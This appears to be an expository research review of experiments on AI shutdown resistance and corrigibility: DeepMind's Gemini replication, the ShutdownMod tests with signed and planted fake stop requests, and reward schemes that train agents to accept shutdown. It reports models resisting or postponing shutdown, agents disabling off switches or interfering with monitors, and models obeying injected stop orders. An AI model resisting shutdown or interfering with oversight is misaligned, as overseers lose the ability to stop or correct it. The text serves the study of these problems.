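A model might resist shutdown because it values staying on, or because it was told to finish the maths problems and it's unclear which instruction takes priority. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to find out which by recreating the maths task and running each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

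| What the team told Gemini | How often it complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

The first figure looks worse than it is because the team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including saving answers or looking around first. Schlatter and colleagues counted only successful resistance. The team also tried the clear instructions on o3 and the related model o4-mini, and both complied in all of about 500 runs.

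Google DeepMind concluded that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour better than an innate drive to survive. If Gemini had valued its own survival, the threat of replacement should have made it resist more. Gemini also seemed unsure whether the shutdown was real. In 89% of the runs where it was warned in advance and still didn't comply, its written reasoning mentioned that the message might be part of the puzzle.

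The team didn't rule out a mild preference for survival. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%. The wording of the instructions also mattered a great deal. In the team's tests, the clarified instructions written by Schlatter's group worked less well than the team's own.

One commenter objected that an AI that resists shutdown in order to finish its task is exactly what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. On this view, the models recognized that staying on would help, but gave priority to following explicit instructions. Another participant replied that the experiment supports the claim that a model may notice that a shutdown would stop it from finishing its current task, but gives no evidence that reinforcement learning has given it a general tendency to preserve itself. The first commenter answered that there is no real difference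 between the two, because an AI that reasons this way about one task can do so about any task.

The commenter is right about the theory. The coffee robot had no survival drive either, and disabled its switch only because it had coffee to deliver. So a drive to finish the task is compatible with instrumental convergence. But the coffee robot's goal didn't refer to instructions, so it would have ignored an instruction to allow shutdown, while these models nearly always followed a clear one. They also shut down without trouble once they had finished, though a model trying to stay on for later tasks would have had some reason to resist.

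This would fit either a model whose goal points to its instructions or one that has learned to react to particular phrases. A good pointer to what the user means shouldn't depend so heavily on wording, since someone who says that the model must comply with a shutdown presumably means it. But if Gemini thought its user had set a puzzle about getting past a shutdown, trying to solve the puzzle was a reasonable way to serve that user.

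### Who is giving the order?

The off-switch game assumes that the robot knows who is pressing the switch. But a language model mostly receives text, and a shutdown order in that text may come from its operator or from a stranger who hid it in a file. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) gave models a way to check who sent the order.

Each test gives a model a recording of an AI working on a programming task, cut off at some point, with a request to stop inserted there. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse, carry on working, or first ask for a check of the request's digital signature. The 63,000 tests covered seven models, six wordings and ten cut-off points in each of 150 recordings. The recordings came in equal parts from SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and real developers' conversations with an AI.

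Overall, the models failed to stop in 0.8% of the tests on software bugs, 3.6% of those on command-line tasks and 1.4% of those based on real conversations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each failed in at most 0.3% of each type of test. These rates are far below the 88% to 95% that Schlatter and colleagues found in older models, but the tests are too different to show how much models have improved.

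Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check and planted fake shutdown requests in files and search results that the models read during command-line tasks.

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without check | Obeyed a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
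| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When models can't check who sent a stop request, those that stop readily for their operator tend to stop for strangers too. Gemini usually stopped for genuine requests, as the first two columns show, but it also stopped for most of the fake ones. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine requests when it couldn't check them and none when it could, so it probably ignored them because it couldn't verify them, not because it resisted stopping. A test that counted only failures to stop would have ranked Gemini well ahead of Fable 5.

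Suspicion that a request isn't genuine doesn't explain every failure to stop. In the tests based on real conversations, models failed to stop about 290 times, roughly 175 of them after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. In nearly a fifth of the failures in these tests, though, the model agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing, possibly by mistake.

Biyani and colleagues had another AI model sort the reasons the models gave. In 12% to 26% of failures, depending on the set of tasks, the model put the task first. In others, it said it had nearly finished. One of the six requests said that the model had used 95% of its budget and must stop at once, and Kimi sometimes treated this as a reason to work faster. On the software bugs, the models gave no reason in more than half of the failures. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that a stated reason may differ from the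 actual cause of the behaviour.

The timing of the request also mattered. On the software bugs, the failure rate rose from 0.3% for requests near the start of a recording to 1.2% for those near the end, and DeepSeek's rose from 1.6% to 6.1%. An urge to finish would produce this pattern. But on the command-line tasks, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6% near the start to 2.9% near the end, largely because it called fewer requests suspicious.

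A model might also stop only because it suspects a test. Two other AI models rated how much each transcript looked like a test, from 0 to 1. The two sets of benchmark tasks scored about 0.95 and 0.98. The real conversations scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 they gave a separate collection of transcripts from ordinary use. The real conversations therefore looked less like tests to the judges, though the tested models may have seen them differently.

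These experiments measure shutdown behaviour and whether a model knows whose request counts, which is one part of a good pointer to human goals. They don't show whether the model cares what that person wants. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would score as fully compliant. Their models were also only pursuing tasks that someone had just given them. A model with a goal of its own left over from training might behave differently.

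### Training systems to accept shutdown

An instruction to allow shutdown works only if someone writes it and the model follows it. Several researchers have instead tried to train models to allow shutdown.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025), Thornley et al. trained simple agents to collect coins on small grids. In one grid, the game lasts four moves, or eight if the agent presses a button, and the agent can reach the most valuable coin only in the longer game. Ten agents with an ordinary reward learned to press the button almost every time. Ten others received less reward for repeatedly choosing games of the same length, and they learned to press it about half the time. In both the shorter and longer games, these agents learned to collect the best coin they could reach. Thornley et al. call this "some initial evidence" that the method could work for more advanced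 agents.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to larger neural networks and to language models. The networks scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than ordinary agents, depending on the training algorithm. Usefulness again means how well an agent does for the length of run it chooses. The researchers also tested two language models in a situation unlike their training, where the models could give something up to influence when a shutdown happened. Training cut the average probability that they would do so from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model.

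The same results look better if we count only the prompts on which influencing the shutdown was the model's most likely choice. Before training, this was more than half of the prompts for both models. Afterwards, it was 1% for Qwen and almost none for Llama. But a model can still often make a choice that is never its most likely one. One successful attempt may be enough to defeat a real off switch, and an agent with a 30% chance of interfering at each of ten independent opportunities will interfere at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

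Hudson tested the reward proposed in *Corrigibility Transformation*. Under this reward, an agent can refuse corrections without penalty, but it earns a small bonus if it doesn't. In the first experiment, an agent has to cross two squares to reach its goal. Each square shuts it down 90% of the time, unless it first presses a button that turns the square off. One square stands for an authorised shutdown and the other for an unauthorised one, and the agent should turn off only the second. Hudson trained five kinds of agent, 64 times each.

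When the authorised square was on, agents with the new reward accepted its shutdown in about 90% of runs, which was nearly every time it tried to shut them down. Every other kind of agent accepted it in less than 10% of runs, including agents that earned a large reward for shutting down. Agents that had no way to refuse turned off the authorised square in 63% to 80% of runs, as the coffee robot would have done.

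The second experiment tested whether agents would accept a correction to the goal itself. An agent earns a point for every piece of fruit it picks, ripe or not. If it picks unripe fruit under supervision, it usually receives a correction that makes it pick only ripe fruit from then on. Across 32 training runs, agents with the new reward accepted the correction in 95% to 98% of tests, depending on how much fruit there was. Ordinary agents accepted it in about 5%. A large reward for accepting corrections worked almost as well when fruit was plentiful, but acceptance dropped to 74% when fruit was scarce.

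Hudson also tried the idea on three language models, by describing the new goal in a prompt instead of training them on it. The models worked under a monitor that could have them shut down. They interfered with the monitor in 73% of cases with an ordinary goal and in 1% with the new goal. This is the weakest of the three results, because the prompt with the new goal told the models not to interfere, so the result may show little more than that they follow instructions. Hudson expects models to learn the behaviour more robustly if they are trained on the new reward, but has not yet tested this on language models.

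None of these training methods gives the agent a goal that points to people's wishes. The agents pursue coins, fruit or a square on a grid. This is deliberate, but it means that the methods' success in small games is not evidence for or against the idea that such a goal would make an AI corrigible.

### Can anyone tell what a model's goal refers to?

None of these experiments can distinguish a robust pointer from one that only matched its target in training. Suppose researchers think a model is equally likely to have a robust pointer to what its users want or a pointer to what its users would approve of. If both kinds of model stop on request 99% of the time, passing a shutdown test leaves the chances at 50% each. If the researchers instead found a test that a model with the robust pointer would pass 95% of the time and a model with the approval pointer only 10% of the time, passing it would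 raise the probability of a robust pointer to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%.

A new version of the Minecraft experiment could test whether an assistant aims to follow the plan, give the person what they want, or just end their complaints. In the original, the same house matched the plan, was what the person wanted and would satisfy them at a glance. The new version could give some people a plan with a mistake that they notice and want to fix, let others change their minds halfway through, and include flaws that nobody can see from the ground. An assistant that aimed only to follow the plan would do badly in the first two cases, and one that aimed only to end complaints would leave the hidden flaws. The researchers would need to find out separately what each person wanted, perhaps by showing them the whole house afterwards and asking.

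The problem is harder for language models, because nobody builds the pointer in by hand. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a way to apply assistance games to them. One language model, the assistant, would talk to a simulated user who has a task in mind, but it would not see the task description. A second language model would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant that fooled only the user would still score badly, which is an improvement on training with users' ratings. But one that fooled the judge would score well, so training might give it the goal of getting a good verdict instead of completing the task.

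Researchers could check their methods on models with a known flaw. For example, one team could train some models to pursue the task and others to pursue the judge's verdict, and a second team could try to tell them apart without knowing which was which. If the second team failed, its failure to find a bad pointer in an ordinary model would be very weak evidence that the model didn't have one. Success would show only that the team could find the kind of flaw the first team had thought to plant. Santos-Grueiro's theorem sets a similar limit for tests of behaviour.

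A thorough test would also need to include attempts to correct the pointer itself. In Minecraft, a person can correct the assistant's guess about the wall by breaking a block, but has no way to tell the assistant that it has been misreading people all along. The household robot that took silence for consent accepted corrections to its guesses but resisted corrections to how it read people. Hudson's fruit pickers accepted a change to their goal, but that goal did not refer to any person.
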